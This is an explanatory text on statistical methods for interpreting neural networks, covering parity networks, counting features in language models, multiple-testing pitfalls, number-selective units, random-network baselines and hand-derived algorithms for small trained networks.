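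Where MIPS succeeded, the hidden states often resembled a and b. Michaud and colleagues found that networks tend to store n whole numbers in n dimensions as weighted sums, with an offset added and along directions that are not at right angles. They suggest this happens because many more arrangements mix the numbers across units than give each number its own unit, and a linear layer can read both kinds equally well. If so, few units in such networks follow a single number, and a table of individual correlations will usually understate what the networks store.

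Later work has avoided or eased some of these limits. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that keeps every intermediate result as a separate number and gradually restricts each part to definite inputs during training. They then fitted formulas to the parts that do arithmetic. The method did about as well as MIPS on discrete tasks and also handled tasks with continuous intermediate values. But it depends on a network designed for it, so it can't explain a transformer trained in the ordinary way.

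Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied running parity in a much larger layer, with 100 ReLUs. They treated the whole list of 100 activations after each bit sequence as a state, without trying to label individual units, and counted two sequences as reaching the same state if they produced the same activations. They trained the network on all sequences of up to ten bits and extracted the state machine repeatedly during training. At first the machine grew into a tree with separate branches for different sequences. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, eventually making the machine finite, and the network became accurate on sequences much longer than any in its training set. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states would give the same outputs whatever bits followed.

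Parity needs only two states, but the trained network can keep redundant ones because states for very short sequences may never merge. The number of distinct hidden states is therefore an upper limit on the number the task requires. To find the simplest machine, the investigator still has to combine states that always lead to the same outputs.

### Counting characters in a language model

The same averaging by count has worked on a large language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model must track how many characters the line already contains, compare this with the usual width, and determine whether the next word fits. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its input doesn't include the number of characters in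 each token.

The researchers replaced the line breaks in a varied collection of prose with new ones at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. This let them label every token with the number of characters since the last line break. They then recorded the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer carries for each token and that each layer adds its results to.

A linear probe after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the counts, as in the thermometer code, did not lie along a line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count and applied PCA to the resulting 150 points. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the points formed a twisting curve like a helix, and in the next three, they formed a more complicated curve. Neighbouring counts were close together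 on the curve.

They also examined units from a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network of the same general kind as a sparse autoencoder, and averaged each unit's activation at each character count. For ten units, the average varied smoothly and clearly with the count. Each unit's activation rose and then fell over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Usually two units were active at once, and their relative strength indicated where the count lay between their peaks. As with parity, r can be zero for such units even though their activation depends on the count.

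Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve serves the model better than a straight line. First, a curve can keep 150 counts far enough apart while the numbers stay about the same size, whereas a straight line would need very large numbers at one end. Second, a curve helps the model compare counts with line widths. The model stores the widths on a similar curve, and some of its attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) rotate one curve relative to the other. A given count then lines up with a slightly larger width, so the heads respond strongly when the line of text is nearly full. If the values lay on a straight line, a linear step could only stretch or shift them, and multiplying count by width would give a number that keeps rising without marking the end of the line of text.

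To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers zeroed the components that contain it in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. In a second experiment, they used a text whose last line had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that count, and added the average for another count, which they varied. Changing only the six components was enough to alter whether the model started a new line. This is much stronger evidence than the probe, because adding the average for a count made the model behave as if the line had that length.

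The researchers needed to know which quantities to average by, and at first they didn't. They began with probes and interventions but made little progress. They had not separated the character count from the line width, did not expect the model to store the width only at line breaks, and looked for each quantity along a single direction in the model's activations. The dictionary units led them to the right quantities, but a few examples suggested only that these units had something to do with line breaks. The units remained confusing until the researchers tested them on text with known widths.

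T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping test on open-weight models. It also finds peaked curves that encode position without a simple linear trend, and reports that automatic descriptions of the units often miss their role in counting. According to T-Tech, a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

Features in large models are not always spread so widely. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form when the researchers fixed all the other neurons at their average activations. They needed about 100 times as many units when they used each layer's outputs, which are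 weighted sums of its neurons, instead of the neurons themselves. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to align features with single neurons. No such function acts on the individual outputs, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to have a meaning of its own.

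## Separating real relations from chance and by-products

A table of correlations between units and features usually contains some strong ones that reveal little about how the network works. Some occur by chance in the sampled inputs. Others are real but indirect, because the unit tracks one feature and a second feature varies with the first.

### Chance correlations

If a unit and a feature are unrelated, their correlation in a random sample of inputs will still rarely be exactly 0. To judge how large it could be by chance, statisticians convert r to *Fisher's z*:

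z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For small correlations, z is almost the same as r. Over repeated samples of N inputs, z is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(N − 3). With 100 inputs the standard error is 0.10, and z for an unrelated pair falls within 1.96 standard errors of 0 in 95% of samples. A correlation beyond about ±0.20 is therefore significant at the 5% level.

This works for one unit and one feature chosen in advance, but a table contains many pairs. With 64 units and 50 features, there are 3,200 correlations. If no unit were related to any feature, about 160 of them would still pass the 5% test. The strongest would typically be about 0.36 if the pairs were independent. In practice they aren't independent, because similar features give similar results. A unit that happens to correlate with the count of 1s will probably also correlate with the number of neighbouring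 1s, so one chance correlation can look like a consistent pattern across several columns.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each pair must then reach p < 0.000016, and the chance of at least one false hit is at most 5%. To pass, a correlation must be 4.32 standard errors from zero, which means an r of about 0.41 with 100 inputs and 0.04 with 10,000. With only 100 inputs, the correction also discards real relations. The correlation between h2 and the first bit is 0.40, so the test would miss it in about half of random samples of 100 strings. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the share of false hits among the hits. If 100 of the 3,200 pairs pass, its cut-off for p is 0.05 × 100/3,200 = 0.0016, or an r of 0.31 with 100 inputs.

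If an investigator can run the network freely, the easiest check may be to retest the significant correlations on new inputs. Of 160 that arose by chance, only about eight would pass the 5% test on a second sample, and probably none would pass again on a third. The new sample also gives a less biased estimate of each correlation's size, because a correlation picked as the largest of 3,200 will usually be smaller the next time.

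Fisher's formula is unreliable for units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on only one of 100 inputs, and an unrelated yes/no feature is present on only one of the 100. The two have a 1% chance of falling on the same input, in which case r is exactly 1. The formula gives a probability of zero for a perfect correlation arising by chance, but 3,200 such pairs would produce about 32 of them.

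A *permutation test* avoids this problem. The investigator leaves the activations in place and shuffles the feature values among the inputs, keeping each input's values together so that related features stay related. The investigator then recomputes the whole table and records its strongest correlation. After a thousand shuffles, the investigator accepts only the original correlations that are stronger than 95% of those recorded. In the example with rare events, almost every shuffled table would contain an r of 1, so 100 inputs are too few to establish any of these relations.

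### When significance stops being useful

With a million random inputs, a correlation of 0.002 is significant at the 5% level, although it explains only 0.0004% of the variance in a unit's activation. Almost every unit depends at least slightly on almost every feature, so a large enough sample will make nearly every correlation in the table significant. The investigator then has to consider how large each correlation is.

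If the investigator has run every possible input, there is no sampling error to test for. The correlation of 0.40 between h2 and the first bit is exact because it was computed from all sixteen possible strings. Putting N = 16 into Fisher's formula gives p = 0.12, which would normally count as no evidence of a relation, but the formula assumes the strings are a sample from a larger set.

A large and exact correlation may still be unremarkable, because untrained networks have them too. Take a unit that adds the four bits with random weights w₁ to w₄, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on 0. Over all sixteen strings, its correlation with k is

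r = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) / (2√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²))

The size of r exceeds 0.52, the figure for h1, in 37% of such units, and 0.81, the figure for h2, in about 10%. This happens because the unit and k are both sums of the same four bits. Longer inputs weaken the effect. With n bits, the typical size of r is 1/√n, or 0.25 for 16 bits.

The correlation ratio is harder to raise by chance. For these units η² equals r², so it is 1 only if all four weights are equal. Threshold units can reach 1 more easily, because a unit with four positive random weights and a low enough threshold is on for every string except 0000, like h1. Finding only h1 in a trained network would therefore be weak evidence that training had built a counter, while finding h1 to h4 together would be much stronger.

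### Number neurons in image networks

A dispute about image networks shows why these comparisons matter. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to recognise objects in 1.2 million photographs. They then showed it images of dots to test whether any units responded to the number of dots, though its training had not involved counting.

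The images showed 16 different numbers of dots (1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30) in three styles. In the standard style, all dots were about the same size, so the total area of the dots increased with their number. The second style kept the total area and the density constant. The third used various shapes and kept the outline around the whole group the same. There were seven images for each combination of number and style, or 336 in total.

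For each of the 37,632 units in the last layer, Nasr and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the spread within the groups would explain. They called a unit number-selective if its activation differed between numbers (p < 0.01) but did not differ significantly between styles, and if the effect of number did not change significantly with style. They found 3,601 such units (9.6%). Each responded most to a preferred number and less to numbers further away. The averaged response curves were more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one, as they are for neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex.

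Multiple testing alone cannot explain this result. A test at the 1% level would select about 376 unrelated units by chance, roughly a tenth of the number Nasr and colleagues found. They also had evidence that the units carried usable information. A small additional network, given only the selective units' activations, learned to judge whether two new images contained the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was wrong, the units' response to their preferred number averaged 91% of its usual level.

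Nasr and colleagues concluded that number selectivity can emerge as a by-product of exposure to natural images. To support that explanation, they needed to compare their network with one never trained on images, but they did not report this comparison.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the same network random weights and ran the same analysis with the same images. They found that 12.8% of the units were number-selective, more than in the trained network, and the averaged curves again resembled those of monkey neurons. Training on photographs was therefore not necessary to produce these units.

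Zhang and Wu also repeated the test on the trained network with more images. With 20 images per combination, about 2% of the units were selective, and with 80, none were. They concluded that Nasr and colleagues had used too few images for so many units, and that the number sense did not exist.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A test at the 1% level has the same false-positive rate at any sample size, so if the selective units had been ordinary false positives, about 1% of the units would have kept passing as Zhang and Wu used more images. The number probably fell to zero because the definition also requires that style have *no significant* effect. With seven images per combination, the test detects an effect of style only when the variance between styles reaches 3.2% of the variance within combinations, but with 100 images, 0.19% is enough. A larger sample therefore disqualifies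 units that respond mainly to number but also very slightly to the dots' appearance.

Another of Zhang and Wu's results supports this reading. They trained a network of the same design to classify images by their number of dots, and it was 95.6% accurate on new images of the same kind. About 60% of its units were still selective at 100 images per combination, so a network can meet the definition if it has learned to ignore style. When Zhang and Wu made the dots' sizes vary by 50% more than in training, the share of selective units fell to zero at 100 images. But the network still chose the right one of the sixteen numbers 64.2% of the time, about ten times the rate for guessing, so it had information about number that the count of selective units did not show.

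A better analysis would report how much of each unit's variance comes from number, how much from style and how much from the two together. These shares do not change systematically with sample size, apart from a small upward bias in small samples. A unit with 90% of its variance from number and 1% from style would be recognizable as responding mainly to number, whether the investigator used 336 images or 4,800.

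Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) obtained a similar result with a different baseline in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They shuffled the weights of the filters within each layer of AlexNet, an image network, which kept the weights' values but destroyed the arrangement that training had produced. They then showed the network 1 to 30 dots in three styles and again found units tuned to number. The group's full paper, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021), adds that these units let an untrained network compare numbers.

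Zhang and Wu took number units in an untrained network as proof that the analysis was flawed. Kim and colleagues made nearly the same observation but saw it as a discovery about where a sense of number might come from. KAIST, the Korean university where they did the work, presents the result as a sign that innate abilities can arise from the structure of a layered network, without any learning.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper on a related effect, describes number-selective units as weighted sums of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls, which is a plausible account of how random weights produce this tuning. In the four-bit network, for example, h1 rises when k reaches 1, and 1 − h2 falls when k reaches 2. Their sum is 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 as k goes from 0 to 4, so a ReLU that subtracts 1 from it responds only when k is 1. With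 enough units that rise and fall at different points, random weights will produce some sums with a peak.

Training may still matter for more realistic images. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one and concluded that how groups of units encode number in such scenes depends on experience. It suggests that a network has to separate objects from their background before it can respond to how many there are, which is easy with images of dots.

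The existence of these units also doesn't show that a network uses them. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, found units that responded most to images with no dots, and reported that removing them specifically impaired judgements of zero. This kind of ablation provides evidence that the network uses the units, which tuning curves cannot provide, but it doesn't show whether training created them.

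### Features that vary together

The three styles of image were meant to separate number from features such as area and density, as were the balanced arrays that Roitman and colleagues showed to monkeys. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, note that some researchers think people judge number from these features. Features of bit strings can also be correlated, even when the bits are independent.

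Suppose a hidden unit reads eight bits and holds their value as a binary number, V = 128x₁ + 64x₂ + … + x₈. This unit doesn't count anything. For example, it is 128 for 10000000 and 127 for 01111111, although the second string has seven times as many 1s. But every bit that is 1 raises both V and k. Each bit has variance ¼, so over all 256 strings the covariance is

cov(V, k) = ¼(128 + 64 + … + 1) = 63.75

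The standard deviations of V and k are 73.9 and √2, so r = 63.75/(73.9 × 1.414) = 0.61. This correlation is higher than the one between h1 and the count in the four-bit network, and neither more inputs nor a stricter test would remove it.

A regression on both features again identifies the right one, with a weight of 1 for V and 0 for k. For a unit that really counts ones, the weights are reversed, although its correlation with V is also 0.61.

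This works only if the right feature is on the list. If the investigator had listed k and the first bit but not V, the regression would give

V ≈ 18k + 110x₁

with an R² of 0.86. The fit is good, and the investigator might conclude that the unit combines the first bit with a count. The count has a positive weight here only because it stands in for the other seven bits.

A regression can also mislead if it assumes the wrong shape for a relation. A threshold unit that switches on when V is at least 128 is completely determined by V, but not linearly. In a linear regression of the unit's activation on V and the count k, with all three standardized, V has a weight of 1.04 and k a weight of −0.28. The negative weight comes only from fitting a line to a step and doesn't mean that the count inhibits the unit. Using a separate average for each value of V instead of a line would remove it.

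Researchers have used regression in this way on networks that compare numbers of dots. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) trained 144 networks on unlabeled images, then added a simple classifier to choose which of two images had more dots. The study predicted each network's choices from differences in number, size and spacing. Number had the largest effect, but size and spacing also biased the choices, as they do in people. Further training strengthened the effect of number. The smallest difference the networks could reliably detect also fell from 0.32 to 0.22 on a standard measure, a change within the range seen during childhood.

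This result is more useful than a count of number-selective units because it accounts for a network responding to several features and estimates how much each contributes. However, it describes only the network's choices. Showing where those contributions arise would require running the same regression on each hidden unit.

### Simple features take up more room

The size of a relation can also mislead, because one feature may account for much more of a network's activity than another that matters just as much. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of the same input. They varied how complex the features were, how common they were and the order in which the network learned them. These changes had little effect on each feature's role in the network's behaviour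 but a large effect on how strongly the hidden layers represented it. Features that are a weighted sum of the inputs tended to be represented more strongly than complex ones, and features learned early more strongly than those learned late.

For example, suppose a network must output both the first bit and the parity of four bits. One hidden unit holds three times the first bit and another holds the parity. The output layer divides the first unit by 3, so the scaling doesn't affect the output and both answers are always right. The first bit and the parity are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so the first bit accounts for 90% of the variance in these two units and the parity for 10%. Principal component analysis would rank the first bit above the parity, and an investigator who kept only components that explain more than 15% of the variance would discard the parity.

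If one unit holds the sum of these two values, its correlation is 0.95 with the first bit and 0.32 with the parity. A later layer that also gets the first bit from elsewhere can subtract it and recover the parity exactly, so the low correlation with parity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

In a later paper, *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues discuss why this happens. Simple features tend to be learned first, and training a network on the harder feature beforehand narrows the gap, but learning order does not account for all of it. It may also matter that a complex feature can be represented in more ways. For instance, a network can find the parity of two bits by computing "at least one is 1" and subtracting "both are 1", or by using one unit for 10 and another for 01 and adding them. No weighted sum of the first pair of units gives either unit in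 the second, so a feature may be spread over several partial results that do not resemble one another. The paper adds that other researchers have seen similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

An investigator can rank features by the variance they explain to decide what to look at first, but this ranking does not measure importance. It also favours the features that are easiest to think of, since those are often simple.

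### Standard statistics on a microprocessor

One way to find out how often real correlations mislead is to analyse a machine whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They ran a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors as the chip started the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each transistor as a neuron that fires when it switches on.

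A few transistors had clear tuning curves for the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, some with the single peak a neuroscientist might hope for. But Jonas and Kording knew the circuit, and none of the five transistors whose curves they show is directly related to pixel brightness. They think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. If the screen is brighter in one stage and the processor also runs different instructions in that stage, many transistors will correlate with brightness without being directly related to it.

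Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the chip's transistors to six underlying signals and correlated these with 25 known signals inside the processor. One of the six followed the clock that keeps the transistors in step, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The findings were true, and both known signals matter to the chip, but the findings do not explain how it adds two numbers or carries out an instruction.

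Methods based on relations between parts of the chip did no better. Pairs of transistors were only very weakly correlated, but assuming that transistors work independently gave badly wrong predictions of how often many of them switched on together. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. They correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

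The study is a warning about small neural networks, but some of its difficulties can be avoided with them. Jonas and Kording could not play the games and tested only a narrow range of behaviour, so they could not vary brightness while keeping the stage of the game fixed. With a small network, an investigator can choose inputs that separate the two. Jonas and Kording also correlated the transistors with something the machine produces, whereas an input feature is fixed before the network does anything. A hidden unit therefore cannot have caused the feature, but it may still follow some other feature of the same input.

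Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on machines with known workings before trusting them on brains.

### Choosing and using baseline networks

Researchers can test a method on systems whose workings are known to see what it can miss, and on untrained networks to see what it finds when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, a standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

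The paper reproduces the effect in a language model, a version of BERT with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, it correlates the main components of each layer's activity with whether the review was positive, and several correlations are significant at the 5% level. A correction for multiple tests should remove them. According to the paper, the harder cases are results that easily beat chance but do not beat an untrained network.

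To detect those, the paper proposes running the complete analysis on the trained network and on B networks with random weights, then calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

For example, suppose the best unit in a trained network has an η² of 0.95 with k. If three of 100 untrained networks also contain a unit that good, p = 4/101 = 0.04. Using the best unit from each network accounts for the many chances a network with many units has to produce a good one. As few as 20 untrained networks can be enough to get p below 0.05, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21.

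If the investigator instead tested all 3,200 pairs separately with a Bonferroni correction, the test would have to be able to produce a p-value as low as 0.000016, which would take 63,999 random networks. That may be feasible for a network with 24 parameters, but for most others it is easier to compare the strongest result for each feature.

The paper applied the test to linear probes on three tasks, with 100 random networks each time:

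| What the probe predicted | Compared with guessing or a simple default | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, from BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Probes score well, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia-160m | Every layer much better | Later layers significantly better |

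BERT's layers may still contain information about whether a review is positive, despite these results. Even a layer with random weights gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. In the comparison, a linear probe did not do measurably better with trained layers than with random ones. The paper makes a similar point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely identify from the representations of individual words before any layer has processed them.

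The third task used a more specific baseline, which kept the trained word representations and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the word representations alone had an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through the random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. This baseline therefore separates the geographical information in the word representations from what the later layers add, which a fully random network could not do.

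Another baseline is to shuffle the weights within each layer, as Jang and colleagues did, which controls for the sizes of the weights. A partly trained network shows when a relation appeared, and shuffling the feature values shows how well the probe can do by fitting noise. For the parity network, one can also train networks of the same shape to report only the first bit. If their hidden units follow the count of ones as closely as those of a network trained on parity, the relation is not specific to learning parity. The parity network could still use the count, since a network can rely on a feature that it would have represented without being trained on parity.

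## From a table of statistics to an algorithm

A table of statistics describes each hidden unit separately. For example, it might show that h2 correlates with the count of ones and that the decoy g correlates with two of the bits. To describe the algorithm, the investigator also needs to know how each unit gets its value and how the network uses it. The weights contain this information, so the investigator now compares the recorded activations with the weights.

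### The procedure

1. Write a formula for each unit that gives its activation on any input. "h2 depends on the count" is too vague, but "h2 = 1 if k ≥ 2, otherwise 0" will do.
2. Check that the unit's incoming weights produce the formula.
3. Follow the outgoing weights by substituting the formulas into the next layer's sums and simplifying.
4. Write the result as a program, or as a new network with weights set by hand.
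5. Run the program and the original network on the same inputs and compare them unit by unit.

For the second step, suppose a trained version of h2 has weights of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and a threshold of 1.5. The largest weight is below the threshold, so a single 1 cannot switch the unit on. The two smallest weights add up to 1.9, so any two 1s will. This proves the formula without running the network, and the same check works for 100 bits, where there are too many strings to try them all.

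Weights can also rule out a formula that fits the activations. On the strings 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, h2 looks like a copy of the second bit, but it weights all four bits equally, so it doesn't depend on the second bit alone.

For the third step, let [k ≥ j] stand for 1 when k is at least j and 0 otherwise. Substituting the formulas for h1 to h4 into the four-bit network's output gives

[k ≥ 1] − [k ≥ 2] + [k ≥ 3] − [k ≥ 4]

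which is 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones.

The final comparison is necessary because different programs can give the same answers. One program counts the ones and checks whether the count is odd, and the program that MIPS found updates a single stored bit. Both are correct on all sixteen strings, but neither has a part that corresponds to h2. A program that makes four separate comparisons and then combines them matches the network unit by unit.

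Before comparing a network's hidden units with a formula, the investigator has to allow for differences that do not change the network's output. Units can appear in any order. A ReLU unit's incoming weights can all be twice as large if its outgoing weights are half as large. A unit that switches off where the formula switches on works equally well if its outgoing weight has the opposite sign and the next layer's constant is adjusted. The trained network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams printed, which counts zeros, would match h1 to h4 only after such changes.

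Readers can practise on Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of small trained networks. One counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list.

### Trained parity networks

Networks that learn parity do not always resemble the hand-built one. cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, a 2026 replication of the 1986 experiment, gives examples. Its figures are provisional because nobody has reviewed it and the whole implementation was written in about 25 minutes with an AI agent.

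The replication's main example is a network with four inputs coded as −1 or +1, four hidden units and 25 adjustable numbers. The hidden units are sigmoids, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. After 2,308 passes through the sixteen strings, the network classified all of them correctly.

Two of its hidden units cleanly track the count. h2 has only positive incoming weights and switches on at about k = 2, while h1 has only negative ones and switches off at about k = 3. The other two, h3 and h4, have incoming weights of both signs and are most active at intermediate counts. h3 responds strongly only to some of the strings with one or three 1s. h4 responds to particular strings at every count and is the hardest to summarise.

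The outgoing weights are negative for h1 and h2 and positive for h3 and h4. Suppose the two negative weights both equal −w. Since h1 is roughly 1 − [k ≥ 3] and h2 is roughly [k ≥ 2], their combined contribution to the output is

−w(1 − [k ≥ 3]) − w[k ≥ 2]

which is −2w when k = 2 and −w at every other count. The counters therefore act like the second and third units of a thermometer code and lower the output for strings with two 1s. They do not separate strings with one or three 1s from 0000 and 1111, so h3 and h4 must do that. The resulting algorithm is part counting and part memory of particular strings, and any short formula for h4 would probably be wrong on some of them.

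Other runs gave different mixtures. cybertronai scored each unit on how steadily its average activation rises or falls with k, where 1 is perfectly steady. Across ten random starting points, the average score for a network ranged from 0.20 to 0.90, with a median of 0.60. Some of these runs never learned the task, but even the successful ones ranged from 0.45 to 0.90.

The replication probably overstates how often counters appear, because its hidden units started with different biases, chosen to favour a thermometer code. Another reason is that the score uses only the averages at each count, so the decoy g, whose average never falls as k rises, would score well without being a counter.

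An algorithm found in one trained network therefore may not describe another that performs equally well. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, also report that among thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks, those with equal performance could have very different internal solutions. The investigator has to repeat the labelling for each set of weights.

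### A network that adds binary numbers

A formula for a unit can also show that the network uses a different algorithm from the one the investigator expected. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* (Casey Primozic, 2023) describes training networks to add two 8-bit numbers. The networks took sixteen bits as input, coded as −1 and +1, and output the eight bits of the sum, discarding any overflow.

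Primozic expected the hidden units to act as logic gates, as they had in his earlier experiments. A standard adding circuit works on one pair of bits at a time and passes a carry to the next pair. In 11111111 + 00000001, the carry has to pass through every position, so he thought the network might need at least eight layers. But a 422-parameter network with only three layers, of 12, 10 and 8 units, learned the task perfectly.

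He could not interpret the weights at first, but noticed that many were close to round values such as 0, 0.5 and 1. He repeatedly rounded these weights during training and let the network adjust. He therefore eventually explained a network that he had pushed towards readable weights.

A pattern then appeared in the first layer. For example, one unit's weights on successive bits of the first number were about −0.03, −0.06, −0.11, −0.25, −0.47, −1, 0 and 0, and its weights on the second number were almost the same. Each non-zero weight is roughly twice the previous one, just as each binary digit is worth twice the one below it. The unit's weighted total is therefore nearly a linear function of the sum of the two six-bit numbers formed by the bits with non-zero weights. Primozic compares this to a digital-to-analogue converter, a circuit that turns several bits into one voltage.

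Correlations with single bits would only hint at this. If the six weights doubled exactly from one bit to the next, the unit's total would have an absolute correlation of 0.61 with the most heavily weighted bit of each number, 0.31 with the next and 0.15 with the one after that. An investigator who kept only the strongest correlations might conclude that the unit compares two bits, and would miss the halving that is the clue that it holds a sum.

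The first layer then applies an activation function that Primozic designed, shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave. When he plotted several units' activations against the sum, they rose and fell in waves with periods such as 4, 8 and 32. As a number increases, its binary digits repeat in the same way. The last digit changes at every step, the next at every second step, and the one after that at every fourth. A single unit can therefore produce nearly the right value for one digit of the answer without calculating a carry. The later layers combine the waves and push their values closer to −1 and +1.

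The unusual activation function probably made this solution easier to find. The network worked in much the same way when Primozic used an ordinary sine wave instead, but that also goes up and down, so a ReLU network might add differently. His check of the answers was also less complete than he describes. He counts 32,385 possible inputs, the number of ways to choose two different numbers from 1 to 255, but there are 65,536 ordered pairs of 8-bit numbers.

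### Finding the second-largest of ten numbers

ARC's 432-parameter network has about as many parameters as the addition network but is much less well understood. It takes ten numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and must output the position of the second-largest.

The network has 16 hidden units, which all start at 0. At each step it calculates

new h = ReLU(Wh + vx)

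where h is the list of hidden activations, x is the next number, and W and v contain the weights. After the tenth number, it computes a score for each position as a weighted sum of the hidden units, and the highest score is its answer. There are 256 weights in W, 16 in v and 160 in the output layer. The network is right on 95.3% of random sequences, compared with 10% for guessing.

The same design with two units and two numbers is small enough to explain completely. ARC's analysis of its 10-parameter network led to a hand-set version that is always right. Call its units p and q. The update is

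- new p = ReLU(x − p + q)
- new q = ReLU(−x + p − q)

After the first number, x₀, the difference p − q equals x₀. After the second, x₁, p is therefore ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and q is ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first position's score is p − q = x₁ − x₀, and the second position's score is the negative of that. The smaller number, which is the second-largest of the two, therefore gets the higher score.

ARC also built by hand an improved version of its 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers. The hand-built network is 99.99% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the trained one. The improvement is useful evidence about the method, but it also means the two networks differ on some inputs.

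For the 432-parameter network, ARC began with the weights. After rescaling the units, it found five whose incoming weights are nearly all close to −1, 0 or 1. If n2 stands for the activation of neuron 2, and so on, their updates are approximately

- new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)
- new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)
- new n6 = ReLU(n2 − x)
- new n7 = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)
- new n1 = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

Neurons 2 and 4 depend only on each other and the input, so the analysis starts with them. Let M be the largest number so far, or 0 if every number so far is negative. Suppose n2 + n4 = M before the next number, x, arrives. This is true at the start, when n2, n4 and M are all 0. The new n2 is then M, and the new n4 is ReLU(x − M), which equals max(x, M) − M. They add up to max(x, M), which is the new running maximum, so the same relation holds after every step.

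Neuron 2 therefore holds the maximum of all the numbers before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Here are the five activations for a short sequence:

| Number just read | n2 | n4 | n6 | n7 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
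| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A table of correlations would show part of this. After ten random numbers, the latest is the largest in only one sequence out of ten. In the other nine, neuron 2 equals the current maximum and neuron 4 is 0. An investigator would probably label neuron 2 "the largest number so far" and might dismiss neuron 4 as mostly inactive. The weights show that neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and that neuron 4 adds the difference when the latest number is larger.

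The other three neurons compare the latest number with a maximum. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. ARC calls such a quantity a *leave-one-out maximum*. After 0.4 in the table, n7 is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Neuron 1 leaves out the 1.2, so its maximum is 0.5 and n1 is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

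Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. Its 22 hidden neurons form all ten leave-one-out maxima. These maxima determine the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but not the position of the second-largest, so the network must also use other information in its hidden state.

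The hand-built network's remaining errors may come mostly from replacing negative maxima with 0. The second-largest of ten random numbers is negative in 1.1% of sequences (11 in 1,024), and in those cases the leave-one-out maxima no longer contain that number's value.

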